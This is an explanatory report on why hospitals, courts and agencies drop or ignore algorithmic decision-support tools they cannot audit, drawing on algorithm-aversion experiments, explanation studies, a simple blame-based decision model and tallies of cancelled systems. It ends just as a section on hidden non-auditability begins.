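# Why institutions abandon useful algorithmic tools they cannot audit

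## What it means for an institution to be unable to check a tool

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, child welfare agencies to rank reports of neglect, and armed forces to pick out possible targets. Institutions sometimes drop, refuse or quietly ignore these tools even when tests suggest they would help. A common explanation is that the people responsible could not check the outputs. How much of this behavior the explanation accounts for is an empirical question, and answering it requires some distinctions that people tend to blur when they argue about "black boxes".

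A breast radiologist at a large American teaching hospital studies a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), forms an opinion, and then clicks to see the output of an AI tool. The tool draws shapes over the places it classifies as malignant and gives no further information. Usually some of the shapes lie on areas that the radiologist had passed over. This time they surround a few calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, but leave others unmarked. "They all look identical to me," says the radiologist, who has no way to ask the software what the difference is. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) records the remark, from a department where each doctor evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent under three minutes on the average case.

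### Two kinds of check

The radiologist's difficulty is with one mark on one image, whereas the hospital that bought the software needs to know how well the tool performs overall. The hospital had some evidence on that question, because published research reported that the tool could identify malignancies at rates similar to those of trained radiologists.

A *tool-level audit* tests a tool as a whole, either by measuring its error rates on cases with known outcomes or by inspecting its data, code and weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). In a *case-level check*, a user tests whether one particular output is right. Lebovitz and colleagues make much the same distinction between evaluating a tool by its methods, validation data and performance figures and seeing the reasoning behind a specific result, which the radiologists could not do. The mammogram software allowed an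 audit of its error rates but gave users almost nothing to use in a case-level check.

Users can sometimes check a single output of a tool without seeing its code or knowing its error rate. If a program warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly, the doctor can see whether the official label of either drug lists the interaction. That settles the one warning, even if the vendor keeps the code secret and the hospital has never measured the program's error rate. It doesn't help with interactions that the program misses, because the doctor has no warning to look up.

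In American law, the case-level check helps determine whether software for clinicians is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the conditions. One condition is that the software must be intended to let a clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. This applies however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include drug-interaction warnings that draw on official labels. The mammogram tool could not qualify, however well its output was explained, because a separate condition excludes software that analyses medical images.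 The FDA also recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, which gives a hospital some of the material for a tool-level audit.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, contrasts two competing views of which check should be enough, the "Validation View" and the "Explanation View". Under the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque system's output once the system has passed the kind of testing required of drugs and devices. Its defenders point out that doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials showed that the drugs work. Under the Explanation View, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the system produced that particular output.

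Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. In one imagined case, an opaque system recommends that a breast cancer patient have both breasts removed. A doctor who knows only that the system is accurate cannot tell the patient why this option is better than the alternatives. The argument is persuasive about what the doctor owes the patient, but it does not show that an explanation would let the doctor find out whether the recommendation is right. Holm's discussion of heat maps gives a reason for doubt. A heat map colours the parts of an image that weighed most in the output, but it does not show which features of those parts mattered, and clinicians are likely to fill the gap with whatever they find important.

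An explanation therefore helps with a case-level check only when it directs the user to something they can verify separately, as the drug label does. The same applies to an *AI advisor*, a general AI model that gives advice and reasons in words rather than a single score, because its reasons are further output that somebody has to check.

### Four obstacles

An institution may be unable to check a tool because the vendor keeps the code, data or weights as a trade secret. Even with full access, it may be unable to check a system so complex that no one can follow how the inputs produced the output. Secrecy and complexity both create *opacity*, the user's inability to see why a tool gave an output.

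The other two obstacles can arise even when an institution can see inside the software. First, there is often no known correct answer to test against. A parole board can find out whether a released prisoner reoffended, but not what a prisoner it kept inside would have done. The breast radiologists had a milder version of this problem. They lacked full feedback on their patients' later health, so Lebovitz and colleagues could not say whether ignoring the tool had led to better or worse treatment. Second, an institution may lack the time or staff to check. The FDA holds that software supporting critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation.

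Publishing the vendor's code would remove only some of the secrecy, because much of what a neural network does depends on its weights and training data. The tool would still be complex, the institution would still lack correct answers to check it against, and the shortage of staff might get worse because someone would have to read the code. Lebovitz and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that even access to all the data and logic behind an output may not make it transparent, because people have limited time and limited capacity to process information. Some audits don't require the code, since an outsider can measure a program's error rates by running it on enough cases with known outcomes.

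The remedies therefore vary widely. A *verification aid* is anything that makes a tool-level audit or a case-level check possible or easier, such as a disclosure order, a validation study on a hospital's own patients, a link from a warning to the drug label, or ten more minutes per case. An aid that removes one obstacle may not help an institution if a different obstacle is preventing the check.

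### When a tool counts as useful

A tool is useful if staff make better decisions with it than without it. An accurate tool is not necessarily useful. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. A program that never marks anything would be right about 990 women, making it 99% accurate, but it would be worthless because it would miss all 10 cancers.

A better program flags 9 of the 10 cancers but also flags 90 healthy women. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 9 out of 99, or about 9%. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 8 of those 9 cancers and clear everyone else. The program then adds 91 flags on women the radiologist had cleared, and only one of them has cancer. The program's accuracy is the same whatever the radiologist does with these flags, but its usefulness is not. If the radiologist dismisses all 91, the program adds nothing.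 If the radiologist recalls all 91 women, 90 of them go through further tests for no benefit. The program helps most when the radiologist can tell the one correct flag from the 90 wrong ones, which requires a case-level check.

The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms concerns accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical rules with expert judgment, and the rules did as well or better in essentially all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap roughly as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. In a majority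 of the studies, the experts had more information than the rule did. Most professionals still used their own judgment, a reluctance that psychologists later studied as algorithm aversion.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, regards the finding as among the most robust in social science, but narrower than it sounds. It applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and it concerns only average performance. Recht argues that once everyone accepts the average as the measure, a rule fitted to past averages wins almost by definition, if the future resembles the past. An expert may still be right about the exceptional case. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday.

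The studies also compared a rule with an expert, so they don't show whether a decision-support tool improves the decisions of an expert who sees the rule's output and may override it. An expert who always adopted the answers of a better rule would do better on average, but one who adopted only some of them might not.

One of the first of these rules, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess tested on 3,000 Illinois parole cases in 1928, counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner were favourable. Anyone could repeat the sum by hand, and the published results amounted to a tool-level audit. Professionals were slow to adopt even rules of this kind, so some of the neglect of today's tools probably has causes that checking would not remove.

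### Forms of non-use, and how to grade their causes

*Abandonment* is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a tool. This definition follows *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which distinguishes abandonment from a decision not to build a proposed system. *Non-adoption* is a decision never to use an available tool. In *nominal use*, the organisation has installed the tool and may require staff to open it, but the tool does not affect their decisions.

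Abandonment tends to leave a trace, such as a cancelled contract, a public statement or a news report. Non-adoption leaves less, perhaps the minutes of a meeting. Nominal use is the hardest to find because its records look like those of real use. All the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched clicked to display their tools' results, and a usage log would have counted every click, but it took an observer in the room to see that many of the results changed nothing. Managers also have little reason to announce that they are paying for software that their staff ignore. Any list of cancelled systems will therefore miss most nominal use, except where it ends in cancellation. Chappidi and Singh do include low adoption during a pilot among the factors that lead organisations to give a system up.

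Even where a record exists, the organisation's reasons for acting may be unclear. Chappidi and Singh sort the possible factors into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from stakeholders, difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. Inability to check has no group of its own. A lack of correct answers to test against and an inability to run an evaluation both count as development difficulties, while a lack of technical expertise counts as a resource problem. Insufficient performance is rightly a separate item, because an organisation that tests a tool, finds it poor and drops it was able to check it.

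Four attribution grades express how well the record of a case shows that lack of checking caused the non-use.

| Attribution grade | Rule for assigning it |
|---|---|
| Sole stated reason | The body that made the decision gives inability to check the tool or its outputs as its only reason. |
| One of several stated reasons | The same body gives inability to check along with other reasons, such as cost, bias or poor results. |
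| Inferred by outsiders | The body does not give this reason, but researchers, journalists or critics attribute the decision to it. |
| Contradicted | Documents show that the organisation was able to check the tool, and that it acted on what it found or for some unrelated reason. |

The deciding body may be the organisation itself, or a court or regulator that ordered it to stop. That body's statements at the time count for more than anyone's later recollections. A general complaint about "transparency" counts as a stated reason only if it concerns the ability to test or understand the tool, not an agency's failure to tell the public about its software. Even the top grade of evidence is not proof, because an agency under criticism may find it easier to blame a vendor's secrecy than to admit that it bought the wrong product.

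## When ignoring an accurate tool is reasonable: a decision model and experiments

Staff who ignore an accurate tool may be making a mistake, or they may be responding sensibly to what they know and how an error would affect them. A small decision model helps distinguish the two. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate how any real institution behaves.

### One disagreement between an official and a tool

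An official must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a report of child neglect. The official leans one way and the tool's output points the other way. Let *q* be the probability the official assigns to the tool being right here. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*. An official who errs by following an output that nobody can explain faces extra blame *B*, perhaps at a disciplinary hearing.

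Ignoring the tool is a mistake whenever the tool is right, so the expected cost of ignoring it is *qL*. Following the tool is a mistake whenever the tool is wrong, so the expected cost of following it is (1 − *q*)(*L* + *B*). Following is cheaper only if

*q* > (*L* + *B*) / (2*L* + *B*).

With no extra blame, the threshold is one half, and the official chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. As the extra blame *B* grows, the threshold rises towards 1, so when *B* is large the official needs to be almost certain that the tool is right before following it.

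The official may also be able to check the output. A check takes an amount *c* of time and effort and has a probability *d* of settling the matter. If it does, the official decides correctly and bears neither the loss nor the blame. Otherwise, the official takes whichever of the two courses has the lower expected total of loss and blame. On average, the check saves *d* times that lower total, so it is worth making when *c* is below this amount.

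Suppose that *q* = 0.7, *L* = 100, *B* = 200 and *d* = 0.8. The expected loss is 70 if the official ignores the tool and 90 if the official follows it. The threshold is 0.75, so the official ignores the tool even though it is right in 70% of disagreements. Checking reduces the expected loss by 0.8 × 70 = 56, so a check is worth making if it adds a loss of 30 but not if it adds 60.

Ignoring the tool is reasonable for this official but bad for the people the decisions affect. Over 100 such disagreements, ignoring the tool produces 70 wrong decisions, whereas following it would produce 30. With the cheaper check, the official gets the 80 cases it settles right, ignores the tool in the other 20, and is wrong in 14 of those. The table compares these results with those expected if an audit or a change in the liability rules alters the other quantities. It assumes that the official's credence matches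 how often the tool is right.

| Situation | What the official does | Expected cost to the official | Wrong decisions per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check costs 60 | Ignores the tool | 70 | 70 |
| Check costs 30 | Checks, and ignores the tool if the check settles nothing | 44 | 14 |
| Check costs 60, *q* is 0.8 | Follows the tool | 60 | 20 |
| Check costs 60, *B* is 0 | Follows the tool | 30 | 30 |
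| Check costs 30, *B* is 0 | Follows the tool without checking | 30 | 30 |

A tool-level audit affects *q* by showing the official how often the tool is right. An aid to case-level checks lowers *c* or raises *d*. Liability rules, which determine who answers for an error, change *B*. An institution can try any of these to get staff to use a good tool, but their side effects differ. Abolishing the extra blame leads the official to use the tool, but it also removes the reason to make the check costing 30, because following the tool blindly now costs so little. A very favorable audit result has a similar effect. At *q* = 0.95, following the tool costs only 15, and no check costing more than 12 is worthwhile.

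The audit also has to measure how often the tool is right when it disagrees with the official, which may be far from its overall accuracy. The screening program described earlier was about 91% accurate overall, but *q* was only about 1% for the 91 women whom it flagged and the radiologist had cleared. Even with no extra blame, recalling all 91 would make sense only if missing a cancer were more than 90 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. A radiologist who ignored the flags might be acting reasonably.

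That calculation needed separate losses for the two kinds of error, which are equally bad in the basic model. The model also assumes that a check never misleads and that the official has a definite value of *q* in mind. It covers one official and one case, so it leaves out learning from experience and the influence of committees and lawyers. It also leaves out blame for ignoring a tool that turns out to be right, and adding such blame can reverse the result.

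### How people judge a tool after seeing it err

If audits work by changing *q*, it matters how people revise their opinion of a tool after seeing its record. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. Their task was to forecast how well business students had done, using eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

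Before the main task, the researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and then saw the true results. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each of the chosen forecasts that fell within 5 percentiles of the true result.

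The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. Yet participants who had seen the model's record were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same effect appeared in two online studies, in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. In those studies, human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. The effect also appeared when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

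Of the 741 participants who saw the track records of both the model and the human forecaster, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while people's confidence in themselves did not consistently fall when they saw their own, larger errors.

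Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. A forecaster who expects near perfection and then sees the errors learns that the model is less accurate than they thought, even though it still outperforms people.

The 15 forecasts with known results amounted to a small tool-level audit, which reduced use of the model even though the results were favorable to it. An institution that publishes a tool's error rates therefore cannot assume that staff will trust the tool more, particularly if a vendor has led them to expect very few errors. However, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments on statistical predictions, found that the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller or the human forecaster's gets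 larger. A clear comparison with human error may be more persuasive than a list of the tool's mistakes.

These studies offer little evidence that opacity caused people to abandon the models. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how much of the model's workings people could see, and they thought transparency might help, or might hurt by making future errors more obvious. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) does cite work that gives opacity some role, in which people saw algorithms as black boxes and avoided them even where they led to better outcomes. But a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues, summarized in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), identifies false expectations, lack of perceived control, poor cognitive compatibility, lack of incentives and divergent rationalities as the five drivers of aversion, and does not explicitly include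 inability to check.

It is less clear whether professionals react the same way. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes people as avoiding algorithms in some contexts and preferring them in others, and reports from earlier work that aversion is often stronger among experts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found almost no difference. The West Point sample rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time, and the public 45.1%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

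Such percentages need care because people don't know which advice is correct when they decide whether to follow it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) distinguish two ways to judge reliance on AI. "Outcome-graded" reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. "Strategy-graded" reliance is appropriate if the person relied on whichever they had reason to expect would do better, the AI or themselves. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded measure because two loan applications can look identical and still turn out differently.

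The official in the worked example would do badly on both measures. Of every 100 rejections, 70 would be of correct advice, and the official would also fail to defer to the better judge. Neither measure includes *B*, so neither can separate a prejudice against algorithms from a sensible fear of blame. An experiment that pays people only for accuracy comes closer to isolating the prejudice, so the 2015 results are stronger evidence of it than a rejection rate alone.

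### Control over the output

A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), reports studies that gave people some power to change a model's forecasts. In the first study, 288 people forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

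A third study, of 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. The share choosing the model was 47% with no adjustment, 68% with adjustments of up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when the limit was either 5 or 10. The differences between the three adjustable versions were well within chance. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, so people seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

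Accuracy improved in this study too, because people who chose the model stayed close to it. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average. Letting people overrule whole forecasts improved accuracy less reliably. In the second study, 1,040 people ranked states by air passengers. Those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts chose the model more often than people who could not change it, but did no better.

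None of this helped participants check whether a given forecast was right, so *q*, *c* and *d* did not change, yet use of the model more than doubled in the first study. Evidently, a tool can go unused because people dislike giving up a decision, and an institution might describe that dislike as a transparency problem. Allowing small adjustments does not transfer directly to yes-or-no decisions, which have no equivalent of moving a forecast by 2 percentiles. An official who may overrule the tool already has full control over the decision and has to judge when to overrule it.

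### Explanations and the cost of checking

Designers often attach explanations to an AI's outputs, hoping that users will accept the good ones and catch the bad ones, but in most experiments this hasn't worked. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In those studies, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than if they had worked alone.

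Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanation usually took about as much effort as doing the task. They designed five experiments to vary that effort, with 731 participants in total. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved without help in a pilot. The main measure was how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

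In the first experiment, some of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path leading to it. The path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but had no detectable effect in small and medium-sized ones. Tracing a highlighted line through a large maze is far less work than searching the maze, but it saves little work in a small one.

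When the researchers replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which described the same path but were tedious to follow, participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers turned the line blue wherever it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the sample was small. In another experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

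All of these results are in the direction the decision model predicts. The highlighted line lowers *c*, the written directions leave it high, and the bonus raises *L*, which makes any check more worthwhile. However, the setting was unusually favorable to explanations, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a path through a wall. A careful check was therefore certain to expose the error, which put *d* close to 1, higher than it would be for most real tools.

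When checking was too laborious, the maze participants erred by following the AI, whereas the official in the worked example ignores it. Someone facing an enormous maze has no opinion to give up and no inquiry to fear, so they lose little by following the AI. An official with a view of the case and a *B* of 200 loses less by ignoring it. Laborious checking can therefore lead to blind trust in some settings and neglect in others, and easier checking would reduce both.

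Fok and Weld generalize the point about effort, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm, such as coloring a network with three colors so that no two neighboring points match. Finding such a coloring may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can confirm a proposed one by checking each connection. The maze path also makes an answer easy to check, as does a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question.

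A typical explanation of an AI's output lists the features that weighed most in it, such as a defendant's age or the words that made a review look negative. Fok and Weld identify two ways this fails the user. The AI may be wrong for a reason that sounds plausible, in which case the explanation reassures the user about a wrong answer. Or the AI may be right despite a poor reason, and a user who spots the poor reason may reject the correct answer. Even a more careful user still has to solve the problem from scratch.

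To support the claim, they classified 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people using the AI with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. People clearly did better in five tasks, and the explanations in all five allowed verification. These were the maze, two kinds of question answering, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. In 21 tasks people did not do better than both, and none of those explanations allowed verification. These failures include tasks much closer than mazes to the work of courts and hospitals, such as deciding on pretrial detention, predicting reoffending, treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and detecting fraud.

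The remaining three tasks were ambiguous. Two came from experiments by Bansal and colleagues on judging the sentiment of reviews and on logical reasoning. In both, the human-AI team outperformed either the person or the AI working alone, but it did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence, so the explanations did not improve performance.

The table's perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they were fitting a theory to existing results. Requiring staff with the tool to outperform the tool alone is also a demanding standard. A tool can fall short of it and still help staff make better decisions, which would be progress for an institution that ignores a good tool. Fok and Weld offer a sharper test that others could run. Suppose an AI recommends one of three exits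 as the nearest. They predict that drawing the path to that exit will not help, because the user cannot compare it with the alternatives, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three will.

For some decisions, no explanation could let an official check the tool's answer the way the maze path does. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so nothing on the screen can settle it. In the model, *d* is then close to zero, and no check is worth even a little effort. Whether the official follows the tool depends entirely on *q* and *B*, so a court in this position would gain more from an audit of past predictions than from a better display.

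Explanations that only raise agreement can still help when the tool is accurate. If the official in the worked example followed every output because the accompanying text sounded convincing, wrong decisions would fall from 70 to 30 per 100 disagreements. But the text would be just as convincing if the tool were right only 30% of the time, and wrong decisions would then rise from 30 to 70. An institution that relies on persuasion therefore has a greater need for the tool-level audit.

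### Transparency as a means of critical engagement

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparency has value beyond catching errors. If a doctor can see how an AI model reached its recommendation, they can treat the model somewhat like a colleague. They can compare its reasons with their own and decide on the merits whether to change their mind, which should make them better at the job over time. For this purpose, a model is transparent only if practitioners can realistically find out how it works, either directly or through a second model that closely reproduces its reasoning.

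In an example from Lim and colleagues, a doctor favors one treatment and the model recommends another. The doctor sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic disposition they had overlooked. If the model were a black box, the doctor would have to either act against advice that is probably better or drop a considered judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues describe the second option as a sacrifice of integrity. As in Holm's example, the doctor would also struggle to explain the decision afterwards.

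In this dilemma, the doctor bears a burden even when the tool is right, so *B* does not capture it. This burden would raise the threshold for following the tool further. It also suggests why some professionals might resist an opaque tool even after an excellent audit, since a high *q* gives them a reason to defer but does not explain why they were mistaken.

The argument conflicts with Fok and Weld's claim more in some examples than in others. The ethnicity case fits both accounts, because the doctor can look up the genetic association in a source independent of the AI. Lim and colleagues also discuss an objection from Muralidharan and colleagues that is harder to answer. Suppose a model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may indicate an active life, and that the doctor could use it to open a conversation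 about what the patient values. That may be so, but the doctor is still guessing what the feature means, which is the weakness Holm found in heat maps, and the guess does not show whether the recommendation is right.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its output. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability, and an invented reason will do if the user can confirm the answer from it. Lim and colleagues worry about a language model that writes a justification for any recommendation it is given, which they compare to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision, good or bad. Their worry is strongest where the listener cannot test the argument, and Fok and Weld would agree that the justification is useless in that case. The origin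 of a reason matters much less if it points to a drug label or a laboratory result that the user can check.

Faithful explanations are useful over many cases. A doctor who knows how a tool works may learn that it is unreliable for a certain kind of patient, and so form a different *q* for those patients. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help in this way, and also in auditing a system or discovering something new. The best example in *Critical Engagement* is such a discovery, in which an AI model's use of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, led researchers to a new score for deciding which cardiac arrest patients should receive a particular treatment. But a doctor with a full clinic cannot spend months following up a clue, as researchers can. Lim and colleagues concede that in emergencies critical engagement may not be worth the time it takes.

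They also cite the maze experiments as evidence that explanations reduce overreliance, while noting that the finding depends on the type of explanation and the field. That qualification is important because written directions to the same exit had no detectable effect. They do not claim that transparency is necessary for the justified use of AI, or that it outweighs accuracy. The experimental record is compatible with critical engagement being one benefit of transparency among several, growing mainly with long use. It gives much less support to the idea that showing a tool's reasoning will by itself help staff catch its errors.

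### Which way blame runs

The worked example depends heavily on *B*, and it is open to dispute whether people are blamed more for errors made with the algorithm's advice or against it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) present a mathematical model in which errors made against the advice carry the extra penalty. In this model, if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge suffers more if the algorithm had recommended jail than if it had recommended release.

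In the model, the judge releases a defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than a threshold. If wrongful jailing and wrongful release each cause a loss of 100, the threshold is 50%. An extra penalty of 200 for a wrongful release against the tool's advice lowers the threshold to 100 / (100 + 100 + 200), or 25%. If the tool recommends jail and the judge, having taken that into account, puts the risk at 40%, the judge will jail the defendant, although release has the lower expected loss to society. Staff in an institution with such a penalty follow the tool too much and waste information that only they have, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

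McLaughlin and Spiess give several reasons to expect blame of this kind. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can defend a bad hire more easily if the test scores were good. Errors on the cautious side may attract no blame, since nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if free. The effect could also be partly psychological, if people treat the recommendation as a default and feel losses more keenly when they depart from it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain, so that decision-makers have no default in the cases where their own knowledge is most useful.

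If the simple model also includes *D*, the extra blame for wrongly ignoring the tool, the threshold for following it becomes (*L* + *B*) / (2*L* + *B* + *D*). With *L* = 100, the threshold is 0.75 when *B* is 200 and *D* is zero, and 0.25 when *B* is zero and *D* is 200. If *B* and *D* are equal, it returns to one half. One agency could therefore leave unused a tool that dominates decisions in another, even if the tool's record and opacity are the same in both.

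The forecasting and maze experiments don't show which kind of blame prevails, because participants faced neither. A participant who bet on the wrong forecaster lost a few dollars at most and answered to nobody. The researchers also knew the correct answers, which institutions often lack. Each participant decided alone, within an hour or so, whether to use a tool that somebody else had built. An institution decides through managers, lawyers and budget officers, some of whom never see an individual output, and it can commission an audit of thousands of cases before it commits. The experiments show that individuals abandon accurate tools and that making the tools' outputs easier to check can change what people do. Finding out how often organizations cancel contracts because they can't check a tool requires records of actual decisions.

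## What counts of cancelled systems show

Most government bodies publish no register of the algorithmic tools they use, let alone of those they have dropped, so anyone counting cancelled systems has to assemble a list from news stories, court papers and conversations. Three research teams have done this since 2022. None set out to learn whether the organizations could check their tools, so their findings bear on that question only indirectly.

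### How the cases came to light

For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. During 2020 they asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched media reports and government documents. They found 61 systems, wrote a short entry on each, and studied 12 in depth, interviewing 23 people. Of the 61, 32 were in policing and law.

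The list covers more than decision-support tools. Eighteen entries are bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Another entry is a Canadian payroll system. The list includes no clinical decision-support tools. Its only health case is an electronic records project in Victoria, Australia, which the government abandoned in 2012 after the cost had risen from A$240 million to A$566 million.

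Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, started from campaigns instead of cancellations. Using incident databases, expert advice and web searches, they chose 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone. Owners or governments had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use. This is not a success rate, because the researchers picked cases for their variety and for the amount of public documentation. They describe six stages, which can repeat or occur out of order:

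- Discovery: the public learns that the algorithm exists or that it may do harm.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence by testing its outputs or investigating how people designed it.
- Dissemination: critics publicize what they have found.
- Dialogue: critics and the algorithm's owner argue in court, in the press or online.
- Decision: the owner or a public authority keeps, repairs or abandons the algorithm.
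- Death: the organization winds the algorithm down, and people it harmed may seek redress.

Johnson and colleagues count a decision as abandonment only if the organization made it because of the algorithm's actual or potential harms. That suits a study of campaigns, but it leaves out tools dropped because they saved no money, staff ignored them, or nobody could evaluate them. If a hospital lets a tool's license lapse because its radiologists can't tell correct flags from false ones, there may be no visible victim and no campaign. A definition based on harm also favors tools that worked badly, or that critics thought worked badly, while this report is about why institutions give up useful ones.

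Chappidi and Singh counted AI systems abandoned for any reason, using two sources. The first was the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, of which 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal. They read these and kept 91 as cases of real abandonment. The second was a survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, recruited through professional networks. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and 5 more that respondents thought their organizations should have abandoned.

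### The reasons on record

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that appeared to have influenced a cancellation, which means many systems are counted more than once. The figures below add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
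| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

About half the cancellations involved doubts about whether the system worked. The figure for media investigations is harder to interpret because the researchers found many of their cases through the media. They also acknowledge that desk research often cannot establish whether press coverage caused a decision or merely preceded it.

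Ethical concerns are by far the most common factor in the incident database, which is unsurprising because it collects controversies. Chappidi and Singh found them in 81 of the 91 cases, with bias and privacy each figuring in 41, while a shortage of resources figured in only 4. The paper's text and summary table give different counts for the other categories: 48 or 45 cases for stakeholder feedback, 38 or 37 for legal concerns, 26 or 23 for development difficulties, and 3 or 10 for organizational dynamics.

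The survey results are very different. All 12 abandoned systems had at least one development difficulty, seven had organizational problems such as changed priorities or weak support from leaders, and six lacked resources. Only three involved ethical concerns. Just one of the 12 had reached deployment, compared with 77 of the 91 in the database, so most of these projects ended before anyone outside the organization could have objected to them. The reasons researchers find evidently depend heavily on where they look, so no tally of public cases can show how often organizations in general drop a tool for a given reason.

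### Where an inability to check could be hidden

None of the published tallies has a category for tools that nobody could audit. Such cases could still be present under other names.

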